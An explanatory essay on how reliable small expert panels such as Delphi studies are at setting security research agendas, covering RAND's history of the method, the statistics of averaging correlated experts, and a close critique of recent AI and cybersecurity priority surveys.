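# How reliable are small expert panels at setting technical security agendas?

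## What expert panels do and what it means for one to be reliable

An expert panel is a group of people, chosen for their knowledge, whose separate judgments an organiser combines into a ranking, a recommendation or a forecast. Governments, research funders and institutes use such panels to decide which security problems deserve money and to predict which threats will arrive and when. Most of the panels are small. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) gives 15 to 35 people as the usual size for a Delphi exercise, the best-known kind. A panel of up to about 50 still counts as small, as does a larger one in which only a few people rate each item.

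In security, the alternatives to asking people are poor. Victims hide many attacks, the gravest events are rare or have never happened, and records of past attacks describe old attackers facing old defences. Attackers also adapt, so once defenders close one route, figures on how often it worked no longer predict much. Defenders still have to decide how to spend this year's budget. In *The Delphi Method*, a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, Dalkey (1969) thought that analysts probably usually lack satisfactory data or theory. He called most of what such analysts have to work with "opinion", meaning claims that are better founded than speculation but too weakly confirmed to count as knowledge, and that have a reasonable chance of being false.

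Expert panels are appealing when the answer can't be looked up. In the Cold War exercise *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives*, for example, experts assigned priority numbers to the aims that Soviet planners might come to pursue.

### Origins at RAND

RAND's first exercise of this type led to a report in November 1951 on how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey questioned seven experts: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. Further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and about 360, from a hundredfold disagreement to roughly a twofold one. Nobody learned whether the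 true figure lay in that range. Gordon recalls that RAND had also tried combining the tips of horse-racing handicappers, whose forecasts could be checked within a day.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the experiment publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, after the bomb report had been secret for a decade. They wrote that its purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts, but a panel can have reliability or consensus without the other.

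A Delphi study is a survey repeated over two or more rounds, in which anonymous experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The anonymity is meant to avoid three faults of meetings that Dalkey listed: the person who talks most sways the group, much of the talk serves the speakers' own interests, and members shift towards the majority view.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), a forecast of the next fifty years, made the Delphi method famous. Linstone and Turoff (1975) estimate in *The Delphi Method*, a collection of papers on the technique, that the number of Delphi studies may have reached four digits by 1974. Governments adopted the method for national technology surveys. Japan has run one about every five years since 1971 (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*), and Germany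 repeated Japan's 1992 survey a year later. Medicine became the heaviest user, which is one reason so much of the research on panel methods is medical. A 2008 search of one large publication database found 105 Delphi publications, and Gordon reports that health was by far the largest field among them.

### One exercise, step by step

Gordon and Helmer published enough of their working to let a reader follow one panel through.

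**Choosing the members.** They set up six panels, on subjects that included scientific breakthroughs, war prevention and future weapons, and approached about 150 people. Eighty-two answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were RAND consultants, so about half of the respondents had ties to one institute. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round. Gordon later advised organisers to search the literature, ask institutions for names and ask each expert to suggest others. He warned that literature searches miss people who have not published and that personal recommendations tend to produce cliques. To counter this, he suggested checking the nominees against the required skills in a grid. He expected only 35 to 75 per cent of those invited to accept, and 40 to 75 per cent of participants to respond. At those rates, sixty invitations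 would yield between 8 and 34 answers.

**Drawing up the items.** The organisers of the panel on scientific breakthroughs first asked which inventions the world urgently needed that were also feasible within fifty years, then cut the replies to 49 items. An exercise on priorities starts in much the same way. In Gordon's example, about ten people write freely on how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and the staff turn their suggestions (military intervention, tighter customs, new treaties, surveillance from space) into a list for the full panel to rate from 1 to 10. Panellists can add items on the rating form, but an idea that nobody suggests at the start has a poor chance of reaching the final list.

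For every item, each panellist assigned probabilities to a series of time intervals. From these, the organisers worked out the year by which that person gave the development an even chance of happening. They took the median of those years as the panel's answer and used the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, to show the spread. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

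**Feeding back a summary.** The organisers judged that 10 of the 49 items showed a reasonable consensus and told the panel so. They chose 17 of the other 39 to pursue, at their own discretion, and sent these back with a summary of the panel's opinions, asking anyone who differed from the majority to give reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), by the Helmer of the 1964 study, describes the standard rule that respondents whose answers fall outside the middle half must defend or reconsider them, which makes dissenting more work than agreeing.

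The panel's median forecast for the widespread use of drugs to alter personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, a shift of 67 years within a single exercise. Between rounds, the organisers had reworded the item and the panel's membership had changed. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the spread of answers, but they were even less sure what had moved the median.

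**Combining the answers and publishing a list.** The two organisers charted the medians and quartiles in date order, then wrote short portraits of the world in 1984 and 2000. They warned readers not to trust the predictions too far, because the sample was small and its expertise uneven. But they wrote the portraits less cautiously. The one for 1984 states that "a permanent lunar base will have been established", without indicating how widely the answers had varied.

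**Allocating money.** The 1964 exercise ended with publication, but a funder turns a panel's list into calls for proposals or budget lines, so a small gap between two average ratings can decide which problem gets a programme. According to *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), Japanese ministries acted on a Delphi survey in 1972 when they signalled to companies that they should bet on the fax machine.

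### Sackman's objections

The best-known criticism of the Delphi method came from within RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged about 150 Delphi studies against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires and found fault with nearly every step. Organisers rarely defined what made someone an expert, did not check who had dropped out between rounds, and reported medians from tiny samples without margins of error. He knew of no case where anyone had given the same questionnaire to a new panel later, and few where anyone had compared the answers with what happened. He thought the convergence that organisers prized looked like "manipulated group suggestion".

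Sackman reprinted a colleague's summary of a magazine report about a Delphi study of safe asbestos levels in American workplaces. According to the summary, all but one member of the health panel had taken consulting fees or research support from the asbestos industry. Sackman also disagreed with the forecaster Joseph Martino about how closely two groups had agreed when they independently forecast the same 55 developments. For developments expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino called that a high degree of consistency, but Sackman replied that it meant a band 14 years wide for events expected within about 20 years.

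He wanted institutions, companies and governments to drop conventional Delphi until someone had validated it by experiment. His evidence does not fully support this. He conceded that he had suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were invalid, and he did not compare the method systematically with its rivals, so a funder who had to choose a method that year learned little about what would work better. But Delphi's supporters conceded much of his criticism. Linstone and Turoff called Delphi more an art than a science. Gordon writes that nobody can infer from one panel's results what a wider population would answer, "or even a different Delphi panel", which seriously weakens the case for publishing a panel's ranking as the view of a whole field.

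### Other ways of asking experts

Delphi is one of several formats for expert panels, and people use the label loosely. In a handbook for NASA on setting telecommunications priorities, Computer Sciences Corporation remarked that no two modified Delphi studies had been the same.

In a one-off survey, experts answer the questions once and get no feedback, so their answers stay independent but they don't hear each other's reasons. Committee members argue face to face, usually sign a joint text, and seldom leave a record of who thought what. Groups like this produced the American lists of "hard problems" in cybersecurity. A roadmap is a published plan that lists technical problems or milestones, usually in order and often with dates. It may be based on the work of a survey, a committee or one agency's staff. A horizon scan is a systematic search for early signs of new technologies or threats.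 Experts then normally pick a short list from the results.

The formats are often combined. A funder may run a horizon scan, have a Delphi panel rate the results and let a committee write the roadmap. In every format, somebody chooses the people and words the items, and most of Sackman's complaints stem from those choices.

### Priorities and forecasts

An expert panel's report can contain both judgments about what matters most and forecasts of what will happen, which are different kinds of statement. The 1964 panel on war prevention produced both. Its median member put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 per cent. The panel also appraised 42 proposals for reducing that chance and ranked a build-up of Western conventional forces as the most desirable.

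By 1974 anyone could check whether the war had happened. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10 per cent was the right figure, but with many such forecasts one can test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The verdict on conventional forces can't be tested this way, because it combines a prediction about what the build-up would do with a view of how bad war would be and how much preventing it is worth. No later event can settle whether that combined judgment was right. Gordon adds that forecasts may call for the people closest to the research, while judgments of desirability may call for others who can weigh the moral, political or social side. Evidence can still bear on a priority indirectly, for instance by showing whether a top-ranked threat went on to cause much harm.

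A forecast can be scored only if its wording is precise enough for a stranger to tell whether the event happened. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. When they reworded a vague item about machine intelligence to specify a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, the upper quartile of the panel's answers moved from "never" to 2025, and then to 2000 in the next round.

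A forecast can change the probability of the event it describes. This matters a great deal in security, where warnings are meant to stop attacks. Gordon and Helmer treated this formally. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once people have read a forecast that puts it at x. Where warnings prompt defence, f falls as x rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. An attack with a 60 per cent chance when nobody expects it drops to 30 per cent if a panel announces 60. Only an announcement of 40 per cent matches the resulting probability, because f(0.4) = 0.4. When warnings lower the risk, there is exactly one such figure, so this sort of forecasting is not circular. However, anyone scoring the forecast needs to know whether the panel had allowed for the effect of its own warning.

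### Four things "reliable" can mean

Calling a panel reliable can mean that its members agreed, that another panel would have given the same answer, that the panel was right, or that the agenda it set led to better decisions. Testing each of these claims requires a different kind of study.

Agreement is the easiest aspect of reliability to measure, because every Delphi study produces the figures as it runs. In a 1964 study, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to five-eighths of its original width on questions the organisers asked more than once. That figure excludes the divisive items they chose not to pursue. Panelists agreed less about developments further in the future. For a development expected in 2000, the quartiles averaged about 1988 and 2024. Consensus usually means agreement within one panel, and it does not show whether people outside the panel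 agree.

Finding out whether another panel would agree requires convening one. Dalkey compared such agreement to reproducibility in experiments, meaning that a second analyst using the same approach with different experts should get similar results. He expected groups to do this better than individuals if organisers chose members at random from the pool of possible members, but added that small advisory groups are probably never chosen that way in practice.

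Low reproducibility also limits a panel's accuracy. Sackman wrote that a test can never correlate better with the truth than with itself, which is slightly too strict. In standard test theory, the maximum correlation with the truth is the square root of the correlation between repeats. If two panels' rankings correlate at 0.5, neither can be expected to correlate with the truth above about 0.71. High reproducibility doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two panels from the same professional circle can make the same mistake.

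Researchers judge whether a panel was right by comparing its answers with outcomes. They can wait for the forecast dates to pass, or ask experts questions whose answers the organisers already know. For priorities, they have only indirect measures such as records of attacks, which leave out any attack that nobody noticed or reported.

Better decisions are the hardest benefit to show, and they do not necessarily require accurate forecasts. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from an international systems-analysis institute, argues that planners can use an inaccurate forecast if it separates the uncertainty they could remove from the uncertainty they must live with. Cuhls goes further and calls direct scoring of such predictions "nonsense", because the exercise is meant to get people to discuss possible futures and act on them. On this view, a forecast that fails because a country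 dropped an undesirable technology was still put to good use. This is a fair defence of the discussion, but it means a funder can tell a good panel from a bad one only by tracing which items on particular agendas received money, what the money bought, and whether someone would have paid for the same work without the agenda.

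## What statistics says about averaging a few experts

Even without checking a panel against events, we know that the accuracy of its average is limited by how many experts answered, how far off each one typically is, and how much of their error they share. No later event can show whether a priority was right, so the "right" answer has to mean the rating that a fully informed person with the funder's values would give.

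### Independent errors

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent. The standard deviation (SD) of those errors, σ, is roughly the size of a typical error. High and low estimates partly cancel in the average, so its typical error, known as the standard error, is σ/√n. If one expert's rating is typically off by 1 point, the average of four experts is off by 0.5, that of 12 by 0.29, and that of 48 by 0.14. Halving the error takes four times as many experts. Most of the gain comes from the first few, which is the best statistical argument for keeping a panel small.

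Averaging can help even when the experts aren't very good. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains why with the idea of bracketing. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their guesses bracket the truth, so the average guess is off by only 1, while the two people are off by 3 on average. If they guess 12 and 16 instead, the average guess is off by 4, the same as their average error. The error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average error, and it is smaller whenever people err in opposite directions.

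*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 test in which the psychologist Kate Gordon (not the Gordon of the Delphi studies) had 200 people rank ten items by weight. One person's ranking correlated with the true order at 0.41 on average, but averaging the rankings raised the correlation to 0.94. Clemen (1989) also reviewed twenty years of studies on combining forecasts and called the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of doing so.

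### Shared error

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, lists the usual reasons experts give similar answers: they look at the same data, trained in similar ways, use the same methods and hear each other's views. If a whole field overrates a threat because of one influential paper, averaging its members' judgments does not remove the error.

To allow for this, split each expert's error into a bias b, which everyone has, and a remainder with standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' remainders. Now square the sum of the n remainders. This produces n squared terms, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's remainders, which average ρσ² each. Dividing the total by n² and adding the squared bias gives:

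expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the last term, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, shrinks as the panel grows. The rest, b² + σ²ρ, is the shared error, which adding similar experts does not average away. The bias b pushes estimates in the same direction on every question, while ρ reflects mistakes that vary from question to question but that experts tend to make together. A single question is not enough to distinguish these two sources of shared error.

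The effective panel size is the number of independent experts whose average would be as precise as the actual panel's. Leaving b aside, it equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), a formula that Broomell and Budescu credit to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). However large n becomes, the result stays below 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler described such upper bounds as "remarkably low". At ρ = 0.2, 12 experts count as 3.75 independent ones, 100 count as 4.8, and no number counts as more than 5.

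A panel's shared error can't be detected from its answers alone. The variance of the answers around their average is about σ²(1 − ρ), so strong agreement can mean that the experts are all nearly right or all wrong in the same way. For 12 experts with σ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and no common bias, the textbook formula applied to the spread of their answers gives a standard error of 0.26, but the true figure is 0.52. Sackman noted that Delphi reports lacked margins of error, but margins calculated this way would have been too narrow, by half in this example.

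*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experimental work by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who could see each other's predictions gave more strongly correlated answers, and the crowd's performance could suffer. A narrower range of answers after Delphi feedback therefore doesn't show whether panel members corrected real mistakes or moved closer together without reducing their shared error.

### How much error experts share

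To measure ρ, researchers need many questions with known answers. Much of the published evidence is about the correlation between experts' answers rather than between their errors. Broomell and Budescu collect figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These can't go straight into the formula, because two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated answers and no error. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, makes the same point about volcanologists, who all give large numbers for the volume of an eruption because eruptions are large.

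Cooke measured how strongly experts' errors were correlated in 40 panels from several fields, each with at least ten experts. The experts had answered seed questions, whose true answers the organisers knew or would soon know, by giving a range of values with probabilities attached. Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's range and correlated those positions between experts, finding a mean correlation of 0.39. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in a database of such panels at Delft University of Technology. In the studies with correlated experts, forecasts improved when the statistical model accounted for the correlation.

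In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a survey of American economic forecasts that has had about 40 participants a quarter since 1990. They repeatedly drew random groups of different sizes and compared each group's average forecast with the outcomes from 1968 to 2023. For economic growth in the next quarter, the average of five forecasters had 84 per cent of the squared error of a single forecaster, and the average of fifteen had 82 per cent. For inflation, the figures were 66 and 61 per cent. Their estimates of ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, were 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead people were forecasting.

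| Source of ρ | ρ | 12 experts count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.2 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Cooke, 40 panels | 0.39 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Diebold and colleagues, inflation | 0.58–0.65 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Diebold and colleagues, growth | 0.80–0.84 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The economists' figures probably overstate the problem for security priorities. An unforeseen recession adds the same amount to every forecaster's error, however independently they reasoned, but ratings of importance are not subject to such later shocks. Diebold and colleagues also assume that errors average zero, so any constant bias is included in their ρ. There may well be such a bias, because *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), an analysis of the same survey, rejects the assumption that forecasts scatter symmetrically around the true value. Cooke's 0.39 comes from panels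 more like those in security, but it is a correlation between positions in a range rather than between raw errors, so the effective sizes in the table are approximate. The value of ρ for security priorities is unknown because there is no true value to measure errors against.

The formula still applies on average when the correlation differs from pair to pair, as it does in any real panel. Diebold and colleagues prove that, whatever the pattern of correlations, the formula is exact for the average of all possible groups of a given size if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. Any one group can still do much better or worse than that average, so the choice of members matters.

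### The case for someone from another field

In the earlier example of 12 experts with σ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and no common bias, the average has an expected squared error of 0.267. Adding ten colleagues from the same field lowers it to 0.236. Adding instead one expert from another field, whose errors are as large but independent, lowers it slightly more, to 0.233, even though that expert has only a thirteenth of the weight. If the 12 also share a bias, adding ten colleagues with the same bias does not change the average's bias, while adding one unbiased outsider reduces it by a thirteenth.

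Hogarth reached a similar result in 1978 using correlations instead of squared errors. In his formula, as Broomell and Budescu give it, the average answer of n experts correlates with the truth at v√n/√(1 + (n − 1)r), where v is the average correlation between one expert's answers and the truth, and r is the average correlation between two experts' answers. With 12 experts, v = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the panel's average correlates with the truth at 0.63. Lowering r to 0.4 raises that to 0.75. Hogarth concluded that an organiser gains more from adding members who lower r than from adding the most accurate individuals available.

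The argument fails if the newcomer is too inaccurate. In the example, an outsider whose typical error is more than about 1.24 times that of the 12 helps less than adding ten colleagues would. Beyond about 2.6 times, the outsider makes the average worse. *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a mathematical study of group membership, finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members share the least error should be the majority in a large one. Personal error still greatly affects the average of three people, but in a group of a hundred it has mostly averaged out, leaving almost only shared error.

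An outsider may also be less independent than their job title suggests. Broomell and Budescu asked 16 self-described baseball experts to value players from a few statistics. The experts' valuations had an average correlation of 0.88 in the group whose statistics largely duplicated one another, and 0.61 in a group with more varied statistics. The groups were tiny, but in Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, too, overlap in information usually affects how closely experts agree more than differences in how they weigh it. An economist who joins a panel of network engineers and relies on the same threat reports will repeat many of their errors.

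Demographic variety doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* reports surveys and simulations in which a crowd's demographic mix made little difference to its estimates. People with similar backgrounds can still think quite differently. There are other reasons to want a mixed panel that this formula doesn't cover.

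Disagreement among experts does not in itself make their average more accurate. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* compares two invented crowds of three. The members of the first miss by 12, −14 and 3, and those of the second by 1, −2 and about 0. Both averages miss by about a third of a point. The first crowd gains far more from averaging, but only because its members were much less accurate individually.

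How a panel combines its answers also affects what an outsider can contribute. Delphi organisers usually report the median, and one dissenting answer, however extreme, can shift it by at most about one place in the ordered list of answers. The organisers then follow standard Delphi practice and ask the dissenter to defend or reconsider the answer. A panel can therefore include someone from another discipline and still lose most of the statistical benefit of doing so.

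### What noise does to a ranking

A funder often needs only the order of the items, and some rating errors cancel when comparing two items. If everyone rates both, a harsh rater lowers both scores and the gap between them stays the same. Noise that differs from item to item remains.

Suppose the random errors in the ratings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and item A deserves 0.3 points more than item B. With n raters, the difference between the two items' average ratings has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.41 for 12 raters and 0.71 for four. B would then rank above A about 23 per cent of the time with 12 raters and 34 per cent with four. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 60 raters. Some published security rankings use three or four raters per item.

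Adding raters helps less when their errors are partly shared. For example, a panel may overrate the problem its members work on. If raters' errors on the same item have a correlation of ρ = 0.2 and errors on different items are independent, 12 raters put A and B in the wrong order 34 per cent of the time, as often as four independent raters do. An unlimited number would still do so 32 per cent of the time. A second panel from the same field would tend to make the same mistake.

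### Why the top item is probably overrated

An item reaches the top of a list partly by merit and partly by luck, and the longer the list, the more likely it is that some item scores high by chance. If 50 items all deserve the same rating and each rating has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top item's average will be about 0.65 points too high with 12 raters and about 1.1 points too high with four. Readers can't tell from the published score that the item came first by chance.

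Real items differ in merit, so the top one usually deserves a high place, but with a somewhat lower score. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If an item scores 1 point above the list's average, the best estimate of its true value is 0.75 points above average if 12 people rated it and 0.5 if four did. Organisers could publish these reduced scores, or group items whose averages they can't separate. Doing so matters most when items have different numbers of raters, because the items with the fewest ratings have the noisiest averages and tend to crowd both ends of the list.

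Many agendas rank items by multiplying two average ratings, such as likelihood and harm or importance and feasibility, which makes the overrating worse. Suppose four people rate 50 items that all truly deserve 5 on both scales, with the same 1 point of noise. The top average on one scale would be about 22 per cent too high. The top product would be about 33 or 34 instead of 25, roughly a third too high, because the top item has usually been overrated by chance on both scales. The excess grows if raters who like a topic mark it up on both scales, because the two errors then reinforce each other.

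### What the model leaves out

The formulas apply only to items on the list. If each of the ten or so people who propose items in Gordon's example had a 10 per cent chance of thinking of a given problem, all of them would miss it about 35 per cent of the time. If the problem belongs to a discipline that none of them knows, they will almost certainly miss it. Adding raters at the next stage doesn't help unless one of them writes in the missing item.

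The model also does not account for dishonest scoring. A panellist who hopes for funding can give a favoured topic 10 and its rival 4 while believing that both deserve 7. This moves the gap between the two averages by 0.5 points on a panel of 12, more than the 0.3 points in the ranking example, and by 1.5 points on a panel of four. Using medians limits the effect of one such panellist, but not of several with the same interest.

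Very large errors are a separate problem. On a scale from 1 to 10, nobody can be wrong by more than 9 points, but estimates of money, casualties or bombs have no such cap. When Cooke averaged the percentage errors of more than 10,000 expert forecasts, the running average never settled because larger and larger errors kept appearing. In an earlier comparison of 49 panels that he cites, averaging the experts' single best estimates gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. When the experts' full probability distributions were pooled with equal weights and the median was used as the estimate, the mean error was 3.8 times the true value. Percentage error has no upper limit for overestimates, which exaggerates the contrast, but a plain mean is clearly a poor choice when answers range from 50 to 5,000, as they did in RAND's first exercise.

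Finally, people who answer may give different ratings from those who don't. This shifts the average by the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average ratings. About 55 per cent of those invited responded to Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. At that rate, a one-point difference would shift the average by 0.45 points, and inviting twice as many people would not reduce the shift.

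## Recent surveys of security priorities, examined closely

Three surveys published in 2025 and 2026 ranked security problems or technologies. Their methods were reported in enough detail for outsiders to trace how much the results depended on who replied, how the list was ordered and how the answers were scored. A fourth survey, from 2015, is a useful comparison because its panel wrote the list as well as rating the items on it.

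Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran the 2015 exercise to find ideas for government policy beyond the familiar arguments over encryption, information sharing and critical infrastructure. Mozilla's *Experts develop cybersecurity recommendations* reports that 32 specialists came up with 36 proposals, then ranked their top choices by desirability and feasibility. François, Riley and colleagues (2015), in *Mozilla Cybersecurity Delphi 1.0*, describe a panel drawn from academia, civil liberties, government and the military, security, and technology. The panel ranked the familiar subjects high on desirability but thought them hard to achieve. More money to keep free and open-source software secure stood out as both desirable and feasible. Three of 2014's biggest security scares, including the Heartbleed flaw, had involved such software, so recent headlines may have helped the proposal.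 Neither this nor the fact that Mozilla makes open-source software makes it a bad proposal, but a funder would want to know both.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) aimed to tell funders which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. It listed 105 research areas in 20 categories, and respondents picked the categories they knew. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The first was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The average ratings for these statements were the area's "importance" and "tractability", and their product was its "promise", with a maximum of 25.

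CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, needed topics for its first round of grants. In *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1*, Joinson, Ryan and colleagues (2026) combined a horizon scan, a two-round survey and two workshops. They call the survey a Delphi, but the second round had different questions, so nobody revised an earlier answer.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the four exercises, a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks from AI, run between September and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. Between rounds, they saw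 charts of the group's answers and read one another's comments.

| Survey | People who answered | Items | Raters per item | Scoring | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 32 | 36 policy proposals | Up to 32 | Desirability and feasibility | Mozilla's policy work |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 | 105 research areas | 3 to 16 for ranked areas | Importance × tractability | Advice to funders |
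| Joinson and colleagues | 44, then 26 | 63 technologies, then 32 | Up to 44, then up to 26 | Rank within a group, then two ratings | CRANE's first funding call |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272, of whom 214 finished | 24 risks | 34 to 163 | Average severity, plus a vote for top concerns | Advice to governments and companies |

### Who answered

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited the first authors of papers they had chosen to illustrate each research area. They wrote to 470 people in December 2024, sent three reminders, and later approached 45 more from categories with few replies. Of these 515 people, 53 (about one in ten) rated anything. With so few replies, if those who answered held different opinions from those who didn't, the survey's averages would differ from those of the whole invited group by almost the full difference between the two.

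A shift that was the same for every area would not change the ranking, but the replies were uneven. O'Brien and colleagues had spread their invitations roughly evenly across the categories, but 29 of the 105 areas received two or fewer ratings on at least one scale, and the ranking leaves them out. The missing areas include everything under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability, and everything on the safety of systems other than large language models, such as robots. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84 per cent named machine learning or computer science as their main field. A reader who doesn't find privacy among the 76 ranked areas could easily assume that it scored low, rather than that it had too few ratings to be ranked.

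CRANE's organisers advertised their survey through two mailing lists, personal contacts and LinkedIn. CRANE's own list had 639 recipients by May 2026 (CRANE, 2026), but nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated. Of the 89 people who started the first round, 44 completed it. All but one of the respondents were in the UK. The published breakdown by occupation covers only 42 people, of whom 37 were academics or other researchers, two were practitioners and three left the question blank. The second round drew 26 responses, but Joinson and colleagues collected no demographic information, so it is impossible to tell whether the mix of respondents had changed.

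Saeri and colleagues could track two of their four recruitment channels. Of the 826 people they invited through these, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Across the whole panel, 58 people (21 per cent) did not complete all three rounds, a lower dropout rate than Gordon told Delphi organisers to expect.

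Most of the ratings came from fewer than 272 people, because participants judged severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. Lack of transparency had 163 raters, weapons and cyberattacks had 84, and environmental harm had 34. Those 34 were a small panel within a large study, and they had chosen to specialise in the risk they were rating. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be especially concerned about it.

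### Who wrote the list, and in what order

Mozilla's panel generated its own proposals, but in the three recent surveys the organisers supplied the items. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from published reviews and from conversations with about 15 specialists. Their respondents suggested 16 more research directions, but too late for anyone to rate them.

Two researchers started CRANE's list by collecting more than 80 technologies from sources such as the consultancy Gartner's annual "hype cycle", Deloitte's technology trends and the ideas pages of the US defence research agency DARPA. They merged some, rejected others as irrelevant to cybersecurity or too far off, and kept 63, which they divided into nine groups. Panel participants ranked the technologies within each group by their likely effect on cybersecurity over the next ten years.

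The organisers told participants to leave a technology in its original position if they couldn't decide about it, so undecided responses counted as votes for the organisers' original order. A technology became a candidate for the second round if at least 10 per cent of participants, meaning five of the 44, ranked it first in its group. Five cybersecurity lecturers with no opinion about new materials could therefore have made the first material on the list a candidate by leaving that group unchanged.

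The published list shows signs that order affected the results. In eight of the nine groups, the technology listed first reached the second round, whereas the one listed last did so in only two. If position made no difference, the expected number would be between four and five in both cases. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the order in the published table may differ from the order in the questionnaire, and the organisers may have listed the most obvious candidates first. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising the order of their items, which takes almost no effort in an online survey.

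Ranking within groups of different sizes caused a second problem. Technologies could also qualify with an average rank better than 3.5. All three technologies in the digital group did so automatically, since none could rank below third, but the average place in the group of 15 AI technologies is eighth. Joinson and colleagues recognised this and adjusted the results by judgment, treating small groups more harshly. Even so, the second round included climate engineering and space-based solar power, which their table dates to after 2050, although the study covered the next five to ten years. It excluded AI for drug discovery and AI that trains on users' own devices. A coding error also left driverless cars out of the second questionnaire, so ten people rated that technology separately.

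The survey by Saeri and colleagues had a milder version of the same default effect, because it filled in each participant's previous answers at the start of the later rounds. This saved people time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so stable ratings between rounds are weak evidence that participants reconsidered their answers and stood by them.

### A first place that rests on three answers

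The top area in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking is "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", which means forecasting what new abilities AI models will gain as they grow. Three people rated its importance, and all gave it 5. Four rated its tractability, averaging 4.25. Multiplying the two gives 21.25, about one point ahead of the second-ranked area, evaluations of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

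Suppose one of the three importance raters had answered differently and everything else had stayed the same:

| Third person's answer | Average importance | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (actual) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1st |
| 4 | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3rd |
| 3 | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6th |
| No answer | – | – | Unranked |

The last row follows from the rule that excluded areas with two or fewer ratings. If one person had skipped one question, the research area ranked most promising in AI security would not have been in the ranking. The rule excluded four of the seven areas in the same category.

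The rest of the table has the pattern that noise would produce. Four of the top five areas and all of the bottom four had only three or four importance ratings, while the five areas rated by at least 14 people all ranked between 6th and 25th. Some of the areas at the extremes may belong there, but the scores alone can't show which. Respondents also chose their own categories, so the raters differed from area to area, and a harsh rater's effect doesn't cancel out when a funder compares areas.

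The published "top 15" also does not follow the stated selection rule. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability. Safety in interactions between several AI agents scored 3.86, and understanding how language models reason scored 3.5. Applying the rule to the full results still produces exactly 15 areas, with those two replaced by "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" (16th place) and "pluralistic value alignment" (19th place), which is about building AI that can serve people with different values. A funder working from the published shortlist would have overlooked both replacements.

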